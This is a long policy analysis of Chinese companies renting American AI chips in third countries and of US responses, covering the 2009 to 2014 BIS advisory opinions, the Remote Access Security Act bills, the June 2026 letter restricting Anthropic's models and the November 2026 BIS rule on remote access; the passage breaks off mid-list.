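A Chinese company that wants to benefit from advanced American chips has three other options. Before November 2026, US export law treated the four as follows:

| | Where the chips are | Who holds the chips | Who decides what they compute | Export licence |
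|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Outside China | An operator, usually non-Chinese | The Chinese customer | Generally unnecessary |
| Smuggling | In China | The Chinese buyer | The Chinese buyer | Necessary, but the smuggler has none |
| Owning chips abroad | Outside China | The Chinese company | The Chinese company | Necessary |
| Using a finished model | Anywhere | The model's developer or its cloud provider | Mainly the model's developer | Unnecessary |

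A government that acts late can still stop a rental of computing power, because the renter keeps only the results of its computations and loses the capacity when the contract ends. Smuggled chips, by contrast, stay with the buyer permanently. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

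The difference between renting and owning chips abroad is purely legal, since the machines may be identical. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the e-commerce company Alibaba asked BIS for permission to install 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in those countries. BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Both companies could rent chips from someone else in the same region without applying for permission.

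Two Chinese universities show the difference between renting chips and using a finished model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services* reports that Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 to use Amazon cloud servers with A100 and H100 chips through an intermediary. This let it run its own programs on the chips. Sichuan University planned to buy 40 million tokens of access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, which would only have let it send requests to a model that OpenAI had already trained.

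Access to a finished model can still help a rival developer. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese companies. A limit on chip rentals would not prevent such distillation, because the companies were using Anthropic's model, not renting the chips it runs on.

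### Chips in third countries and chips in the United States

Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, distinguishes between Chinese companies renting chips in a third country, such as Malaysia, and renting them inside the United States. Tan describes both as legal under US law as of May 2026.

BIS has more power over the rental of chips in third countries than over the rental of chips in the United States. It can require a licence to ship chips to a third country and attach conditions about who may use them afterwards, though it had not historically used this power to restrict rentals. For most of Southeast Asia it did not require a licence, so it could not attach conditions. Selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so BIS has few tools there.

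Tan thinks Chinese companies probably use American data centres too, but there is much less information about this. They may prefer third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. The November 2026 rule covers data centres abroad, but The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* notes that Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States.

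The location of the chips determines the channel, whatever the operator's nationality. Osawa and Holmes, in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, report that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. A Google server in Singapore belongs to the third-country channel, although the United States has jurisdiction over Google as an American company.

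### Hard drives in suitcases

A June 2025 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Mint, described one rental by an unnamed Chinese AI developer in unusual detail. In July 2024 the developer used a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began to check more strictly who was using their chips. Late that year the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which they thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

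Its engineers in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard to make once the data had left. In early March 2025 four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. On the previous trip they had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they divided them up to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

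At the data centre they loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

The engineers flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. At 100 Mbit/s, transferring 80 terabytes takes 74 days. Transferring 500 gigabytes takes only about 11 hours, so the developer could easily have sent the trained model home over an ordinary line, even if customs officers had searched every suitcase leaving Malaysia.

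The engineers loaded the data in person, so part of this job was not remote. It was still a rental, because the operator kept the chips and the customer left with the results. If a law applied only to access over a network, a company might be able to avoid it by sending engineers to the data centre.

It is unclear whether anyone broke US law. Renting out computing power did not itself require a licence, but the destination test for selling the chips depended partly on what the seller knew about the end user. There were several intermediaries between Nvidia and the Chinese developer, and the new Malaysian company made the real customer harder to identify. In May 2025, after the engineers' trip, the Trump administration issued guidance warning American companies to take steps to prevent customers from training Chinese AI models on US chips.

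### INF Tech in Indonesia and Tencent in Japan

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia to develop AI for finance and science. Tom's Hardware, summarising another Wall Street Journal investigation, traces the chips back to California. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server manufacturer that ChinaTalk identifies as the American arm of the Chinese company Inspur. A company in Jakarta acquired 32 racks of the servers, with 72 chips per rack, and rented the computing power to INF Tech.

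Lawyers considered the arrangement legal because none of its three transactions required an export licence. Nvidia's sale to Aivres took place within the United States, so it was not an export. The shipment to Jakarta was an export, but the destination did not then require a licence and the buyer was Indonesian. The rental to INF Tech moved no chips. This reasoning depends on the Jakarta company being the end user. If BIS had regarded INF Tech as the end user when the chips were sold, the headquarters test would have applied to the shipment.

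Tan doubts that renting 2,300 chips matters much, describing them as enough to fine-tune leading models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That may be right for the very largest models, but the chips would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in eight weeks if they match the B200 and run at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, made a larger deal in December 2025, agreeing to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip, according to Tan. Introl names the provider as Datasection. Together, the chips have about two thirds of the capacity that would have made a cluster reportable under Executive Order 14110. On the same assumptions as for INF Tech, they would take 86 days to reach 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California and New York.

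Tan also counts this deal as legal. Japan was in tier 1 of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, so a US policy aimed only at risky host countries would probably have missed the deal. Datasection also announced a cluster of 10,000 newer B300 chips in Sydney and plans for more than 100,000 Nvidia processors across Japan, Australia and possibly Europe.

### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

The largest known rentals are in Southeast Asia. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites a Financial Times report that both companies were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The shift accelerated after April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators, which could legally buy the chips and rent them out. One data-centre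 executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

Investors bought chips specifically for this market. Mint describes a fund that lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. An investor who put in $5 million recalled the advice to "move fast before the rules tighten up". In March and April 2025 Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan, more than in all of 2024.

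By late 2026 much of the capacity was in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites there hold about 94% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs the two largest and gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. According to ChinaTalk, this customer is probably ByteDance.

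Most of the remaining tracked capacity is at a site that the American company Oracle runs on the Indonesian island of Batam. In early November 2026 Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern. BIS had not yet issued its rule on remote access, so informal pressure on an American operator was evidently enough to stop the deal.

The leases Jacobs describes were lawful at the time, provided the operators had obtained their chips legally. That condition is in doubt for Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of the company. If chips went to China without a licence, that was smuggling. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them over the internet, it may have been lawful renting.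 But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, the company needed a licence even to buy the chips.

DeepSeek seemed to be an exception to the move abroad, since Jacobs reports that it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China. In November 2026, however, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed recent models on Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard. China cannot legally import those chips, so the companies must have rented or smuggled them, but DePue's finding does not show which.

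### Estimates of scale

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates lower and upper bounds on the computing power that Chinese companies rent. Adding up reported rentals gives the lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves 16 million. Removing the capacity that leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduces this to about 9 million. Chinese companies would reach that figure only if they rented every AI chip on the commercial market, and King considers 670,000 much more likely if the reports are accurate.

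ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and adds the values up. The inputs include a large ByteDance cluster run by Oracle in Johor, projects by Tencent and Alibaba, and the INF Tech rental, whose size is fairly certain. The simulation then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

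The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published a forecast in October 2026 that also covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggling. The Russian technology site ServerNews gives the forecast's absolute figures, and Business Standard gives the shares.

| Estimate | Rented H100-equivalents | Importance for China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound, May 2026 | 670,000 | Over 60% more compute | Reported rentals |
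| King, upper bound, May 2026 | 9 million | Not a forecast of actual use | All chips available to rent |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) | Over a third of all its compute | Simulation, with an allowance for undiscovered rentals |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | About a quarter of all its compute | Forecast of every source of supply |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | About a third of all its compute | Same forecast |
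| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | A fifth of all its compute, a third of what can train leading models | New model of China's supply |

The percentages differ more than the chip counts because the analysts disagree about how much computing power China has without renting. King's figure of over 60% implies that China has at most 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting. ChinaTalk's April estimate was 1.8 million, including smuggled chips, and King's 670,000 would add only 37% to that. The percentage also depends on whether rentals are measured as an increase or as a share of the total. If a country owns 100 chips and rents 60, renting adds 60% to what it owns and makes up 37.5% of what it uses.

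ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from over a third in April to a fifth in November, even though its estimate of rented chips rose. It had replaced its model between the two estimates, so the fall does not show that Chinese companies were renting less. The Institute for Progress forecast that they would rent nearly three times as much computing power by the end of 2027 as in 2026, but that was before the United States restricted the rentals.

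Apart from King's upper bound, the estimates for 2026 are within a factor of two of each other. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on much of the same reporting about a few big sites. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts one campus in Johor at 584,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of ChinaTalk's latest total, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. Epoch AI bases its figure on satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, which are reasonable evidence of how many chips a site can run but do not identify the customers.

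*How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* tries to check ChinaTalk's April chip count by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI services need. Both methods give 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the demand estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. Even a precise total would not show how many of the chips were rented.

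### How useful the rented chips are

Large-scale training needs fast connections between the chips, not between the chips and the engineers. The delay in sending signals between China and data centres abroad is therefore a poor reason to doubt that Chinese companies could use rented chips for such training, although ChinaTalk doubted it for that reason in April. By November ChinaTalk regarded rented chips as especially valuable for training, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do.

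Some developers depend on overseas data centres far more than the national average suggests. Lin quotes an analyst who believes Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more than others do. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* points out that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, while smaller developers have smaller reserves and less income from other businesses.

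### What public data cannot show

Nobody outside the industry can tell how much of a rented cluster is used to train new models rather than to run finished ones or recommend videos. Public reports also mix chips a customer has reserved with chips already running. ChinaTalk considers smaller specialist cloud companies the least understood part of the market. It has heard many accounts of Chinese customers asking them for capacity, but does not know how many of the companies agreed.

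Rentals inside the United States are just as obscure. King knows of no cloud provider that tells the US government how much its Chinese customers use AI chips. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer.

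## Whether remote access should be controlled like an export

In 2009, years before anyone trained large AI models in the cloud, BIS decided that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent American chips abroad. Many members of Congress now want to give the agency explicit power to license such services. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export law to restrict foreign access to two finished AI models.

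### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) issued its first advisory opinion on cloud computing in reply to a question about companies that let customers store data or run programs on the companies' machines. An advisory opinion is a letter explaining how BIS regulations apply to facts a company has described. BIS reasoned that its regulations apply to commodities, software and technology, and that a provider of computing capacity ships none of these to the user. It therefore concluded that the service falls outside the regulations.

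BIS drew several consequences from this:

- Providers did not have to ask customers about their nationality.
- If a customer sent controlled results abroad, the provider did not normally count as the exporter.
- A provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions would still be exporting those.
- Americans still needed a licence to provide computing power if they knew it would directly assist missile projects in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

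The letter also dealt with an older restriction on remote use. Exporters could ship some computers without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS kept this condition for individual machines but waived it for cloud services in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. BIS could therefore already restrict remote use by attaching conditions to the hardware, and it stopped doing so for these cloud services for practical reasons that are much weaker when a customer reserves 2,000 identified chips for two months.

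In its second opinion, which an archived agency list dates to January 2011, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that cloud companies do not become "deemed exporters" by employing foreign IT workers, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011). The firm said the opinions put the burden of compliance on the user of a cloud service, not the provider.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to finished software that foreigners use on an American server without downloading it. The user sends in data and gets processed data back, so there is "no export of software", although BIS added that there may be an export of technology. DeButts (2014) thought the three opinions together gave a complete account of how providers could serve foreign customers without a licence.

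An advisory opinion covers only the facts in the request. The 2009 request described customers running "pre-determined programs" on shared machines, which differs considerably from training a new model on thousands of reserved chips. BIS could have drawn that distinction at any time, but it took no action on rentals until 2025. That year, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, it warned that providing chips for training AI models could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other embargoed countries. This was an end-use control, a rule triggered by what someone will do with an item, so it did not cover ordinary commercial rentals.

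### The case for control

Supporters of control usually call the 2009 position a loophole. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. The United States restricts chip sales to limit what China and other adversaries can do with AI, not how many chips they own.
2. A company that rents chips can do nearly everything with them that an owner can.
3. So a rule that covers only shipments lets restricted companies obtain the capability that the rule aims to deny them.
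4. Restricting rentals would cost the United States less than allowing them.
5. So the United States should restrict rentals as it restricts shipments.

A letter to the Senate from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and three co-signatories (ARI, 2026) gives evidence for the first three steps. According to the letter, iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that the United States has sanctioned over human rights, used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers. The letter also cites a study of thousands of Chinese military AI contracts, which found that nearly three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. A rule that restricted only rentals by defence contractors would therefore miss most of these suppliers.

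### Objections to each premise

The first premise concerns the purpose of chip controls. American policy also has commercial aims. Tan describes a Trump administration strategy of making foreign buyers, including China, depend on American technology, and Nvidia argues that access to its chips keeps developers in the American ecosystem. On this view, rentals help the United States by earning revenue and keeping Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software. Supporters of control reply that these customers are competitors who could use American computing power to catch up with American models and then take their market share.

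American companies also have less revenue at stake than the size of the rental market suggests. When a Singaporean operator rents chips to a Chinese company, the operator collects the rent, while the American companies earn money from selling the hardware. If Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else, it would lose little.

The second premise concerns whether renting chips is as good as owning them. Tan accepts that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips to be physically present, but considers the cloud more than sufficient for training leading models and analysing intelligence, the uses that most worry supporters of control.

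A more serious objection is that the United States can wait until China's AI becomes more threatening, because renters are easier to stop than owners. But cutting off the chips does not take back a model that the customer has already trained and copied. The 2,000 B200s in the Malaysian example could train a model to the EU's systemic-risk threshold in about 64 days, so a government that waited for evidence of danger might well act too late. It would also need legal power over the rental before it could order a foreign operator to end it. The option of a later cut-off is therefore a reason to delay using the power, which Congress should still grant in advance.

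Rentals may also let American intelligence agencies watch Chinese developers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. This benefit depends on who owns the data centre, because an agency can serve an order on Microsoft much more easily than on a Singaporean operator in Johor. Most of the known Chinese rentals are with operators that are not American. Watching a training run also does not stop it, though the government could use what it learns to decide when to intervene.

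The third premise, that remote access is a loophole, follows if the first two are true, but it shows only that the law is inconsistent. Congress could also make the law consistent by allowing more chip sales instead of controlling remote access. Someone who thinks the chip controls have failed could accept the premise and prefer that option, so the argument mainly persuades people who already support the controls.

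The fourth premise concerns the drawbacks of control. Some fear that it would speed up Chinese chip-making. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares chip controls with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the restrictions. The article also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

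The satellite case is a fair warning about controls on hardware, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence about rentals. Huawei's shipments grew while Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips legally, so the rentals evidently did not remove the demand for Chinese chips. Beijing has also been pressing its technology companies to buy domestic chips. Controlling rentals could still speed up the shift to Chinese chips, and some data centres in third countries might switch to Chinese suppliers to avoid American paperwork. Tan expects them to find switching difficult in the near term because China has few AI chips to spare for export.

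Retaliation is a better-documented risk. After the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on rare-earth exports, partly in response to American tariffs. The two governments suspended these measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American defence manufacturers need. Supporters can answer that controlling remote access would also give Washington bargaining power, because permission to buy a mid-range chip is worth more to a company that cannot rent a better one. Neither side can show how much weight Beijing would give to retaliating and how much to bargaining for chips.

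Finally, Tan reports the argument that the United States can block rentals only once, so if it does so now for a modest gain, it will have nothing left to threaten when Chinese AI is more dangerous. But waiting also weakens the threat as China makes more of its own chips. The right time depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows compared with the danger from Chinese models. The US rule of November 2026 has already used some of this leverage by restricting large rentals abroad.

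### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind American export controls, authorises control of exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations, but the new act would not itself ban any rental. BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which chips, customers and uses need a licence.

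A 2024 version of the bill in the U.S. Congress passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the trade lawyer Wise. The Senate has its own text, S. 3519, which the Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and the Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced in December 2025. The two differ considerably:

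| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Which items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Which services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) |
| User's location | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
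| Required finding by the Commerce Secretary | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| End date | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Commerce Control List names the goods, software and technology, including advanced AI chips, that BIS considers sensitive enough to describe individually. Most ordinary products are under US jurisdiction but not on the list. The House bill would therefore let BIS regulate the remote use of an office computer if the Secretary found a serious risk.

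The Senate bill covers customers based on their location or their headquarters. It covers a company located in China, even if its parent is German, and a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is Chinese. It also covers anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of a listed government, which could include Chinese citizens living abroad, since China can regulate its own nationals anywhere.

The Senate bill gives a non-exhaustive list of serious risks, such as training a model that makes it much easier to build biological weapons, automates cyberattacks, or evades human control by deception. The bill's reach depends more on the words "has demonstrated". If they refer to a type of chip, one dangerous model trained on B200s might justify a rule for all B200 rentals. If they refer to particular machines, BIS would have to wait for a dangerous use of each cluster before it could regulate access to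 it. The House's wording, "could pose", would not require BIS to wait, but it leaves the Secretary with far more discretion.

Either bill would let BIS require a licence for the Malaysian rental if the chips are subject to US regulations and the Secretary makes the necessary finding. Both could also apply when Chinese companies in Shanghai rent data centres in Texas, which the November 2026 rule does not cover. Tan thinks it is sensible to cover both kinds of rental, because a rule that covered only foreign data centres would encourage customers to move to American ones.

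Neither bill clearly covers engineers who fly to the data centre, as one Chinese developer's engineers did in March 2025, carrying hard drives. Someone who works next to the chips is not using them "from a location other than where the item is physically located". Neither bill defines "location", which could mean the building or the country. If it means the country, a team in a Kuala Lumpur hotel could use chips in Johor without "remote access". Under the Senate bill, a Chinese company could also open an office in California and rent American chips from there, because its users would be inside the United States.

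By early December 2026 the Senate had not passed the act. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Their main idea may survive through the AI OVERWATCH Act, a separate measure that could be attached to the annual defence bill. The original version of that measure covered hardware and would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the revised version includes provisions on remote access that McCormick supports, and that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the defence bill.

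This would be stronger than the Remote Access Security Act, which leaves the decision to BIS. Lau and colleagues describe the revised text as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Negotiators had not yet released the final wording, and both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

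### From rented machines to finished software

The choice of services determines how far the law extends beyond training on rented chips:

| Services covered | What BIS could newly license | What a customer could still do freely |
|---|---|---|
| IaaS | Renting machines to run one's own software | Train the same model on a managed platform |
| IaaS and PaaS | Building or training a model on a platform that the provider manages | Use a model or program that someone else has built |
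| IaaS, PaaS and SaaS | Using finished software, including AI models | Use services without a serious-risk finding |

A law limited to IaaS, like the Senate bill, would be easy to avoid. Suppose the Singaporean operator stops renting out bare machines and installs a managed training platform on its 2,000 B200s. The Chinese company uploads its data and training program, and the platform distributes the work among the chips. Because the operator now manages the operating system, this counts as platform as a service (PaaS), but the customer still gets the same model.

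The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends adding PaaS for this reason. Its proposed wording would expressly cover managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. That seems right if the purpose is to control computing power, because the customer still decides what the chips compute. The word "operate" would also cover a company that only runs its own finished model on the platform. Depending on how BIS wrote the rules, this could affect a small business with a customer-service chatbot as well as a leading developer.

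Software as a service (SaaS) is different because the customer uses a product that somebody else designed. The United States may want to stop a Chinese engineer from using American chip-design software over the internet, or a hacker from using an AI model to find security flaws. But the argument about rented chips does not show that either use should need a licence. That would require a separate argument that access to the product is dangerous, for example because it makes distillation possible. A government might also want to restrict one unusually capable model while leaving thousands of harmless programs alone.

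Baker McKenzie reads the House bill as covering SaaS, with the required finding of serious risk as the main limit. The think tank IAPS says such a bill would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. It warns Congress to set careful limits, but does not think the need for limits is a reason to leave SaaS out. With a recent example in mind, it argues that officials who lack a suitable law may use an unsuitable one.

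### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards against use for cyberattacks. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

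The order came after an Amazon researcher reported that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

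Anthropic understood the letter to prohibit all use by foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Within hours, it switched both models off worldwide, including for Americans, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Identifying customers is easier for an operator that rents out 2,000 chips, because it has one large customer to check rather than Anthropic's hundreds of millions of users.

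It was doubtful whether using the models counted as an export at all. Rozenshtein considers what exactly the government might have been controlling:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary users.
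- **The answers.** Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Detailed instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify, but a recipe for soup would not.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what Anthropic thought the letter covered, and it is the hardest to fit into export law.

The 2014 BIS opinion supports these distinctions. A chatbot user sends data to a server and gets processed data back, and BIS had said that this kind of exchange was not an export of software. But the opinion left open the possibility that technology could cross the border in the process, so the government had a better argument for controlling particular dangerous answers than for controlling the whole service.

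Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises further difficulties. Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a model counts as an export only if it "releases" technology or source code, and a user never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from a program's machine-readable form, and BIS does not treat giving that form to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although a regulation it relied on concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China.

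BIS had issued the restriction as an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. A software company sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted companies and agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", and the company began preparing to restore access (Republic World, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The restrictions had lasted 18 days, and lifting them did not settle whether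 using a model is an export.

The Senate bill would not have supported the order. It excludes SaaS and covers only four countries, so it would have given the department no new power over a French company using Fable. The House bill could have supported nearly all of the order, including the restriction on foreigners in the United States, because a foreigner in Boston who uses a server in Oregon is in a different place from the server. But the House bill would not have helped Anthropic distinguish that user from an American, so a similar order under it could have shut the models down for everyone again.

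## The United States rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought into force a rule aimed at foreign data centres that rent American chips to Chinese companies. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips rather than the rental contract. A supplier may need a licence to ship chips to such a data centre, and an operator may need one to start renting its existing chips to Chinese companies. Companies must obey this interim final rule while BIS collects comments and decides whether to change it. Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, so "SI models" means AI models.

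The rule uses national territory, data-centre capacity and the customer's headquarters as boundaries, in three overlapping licence requirements:

| Requirement | Location of the chips | Companies that trigger it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test of 2023, as BIS now reads it | Any foreign country | A buyer or main user headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 | Over 50% of a data centre's computing power, if the company rents |
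| Section 744.24 | Any foreign country | Customers headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 | Over 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
| Five-country requirement | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Any recipient not headquartered in the United States | No minimum |

For the first two, a company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the listed places. For the third, a recipient is exempt if its ultimate parent is American.

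### The headquarters test of 2023

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. A Chinese company could therefore no longer avoid the controls by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia. But as National Law Review notes, the rule did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and supplied only their computing power to China.

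BIS now maintains that the test covered some of these data centres all along. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's preamble explaining the new rule says the 2023 test "has never been limited" to shipments destined for the restricted companies themselves. On this reading, chips are also "for" a restricted company if it buys them indirectly, or if it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of the total computing power.

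Suppose the Singaporean operator in the Malaysian example has 3,000 B200s and rents 2,000 of them to the Chinese company. That rental is 67% of the computing power, which meets the test. If the operator has 5,000 B200s, the same rental is only 40% and doesn't meet it. The test therefore depends on the customer's share of the data centre's computing power rather than the amount, so a rental of 60 chips out of 100 would meet it and a rental of 40,000 out of 100,000 would not. BIS's wording also refers to a single company, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 40% each seem to fall outside the test, even though together they use 80% of the data centre.

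This reading affects deals that lawyers considered legal at the time. INF Tech, for example, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips from an Indonesian company that had bought them from an American supplier. If INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing power, BIS could now argue that the original shipment needed a licence. According to WilmerHale, BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

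Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. The phrase "for an entity" favours BIS because it is broader than "to an entity". If an investor lines up a Chinese tenant and then buys servers to serve it, it is natural to say the servers were bought for that tenant. But the phrase contains no percentage, so an operator reading it in 2024 could not have known that 45% was allowed and 55% was not.

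BIS's earlier conduct also counts against the new reading. It had advised for years that supplying computing power was not an export, and it did not warn the industry that the 2023 test was an exception. The rule's supporters in Congress apparently thought the rentals were legal too. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the closing of "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", and exploiting a loophole means complying with the law as written.

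### Large rentals under section 744.24

Section 744.24, which is new, has a fixed size threshold. A supplier needs a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- It is sending advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software or technology.
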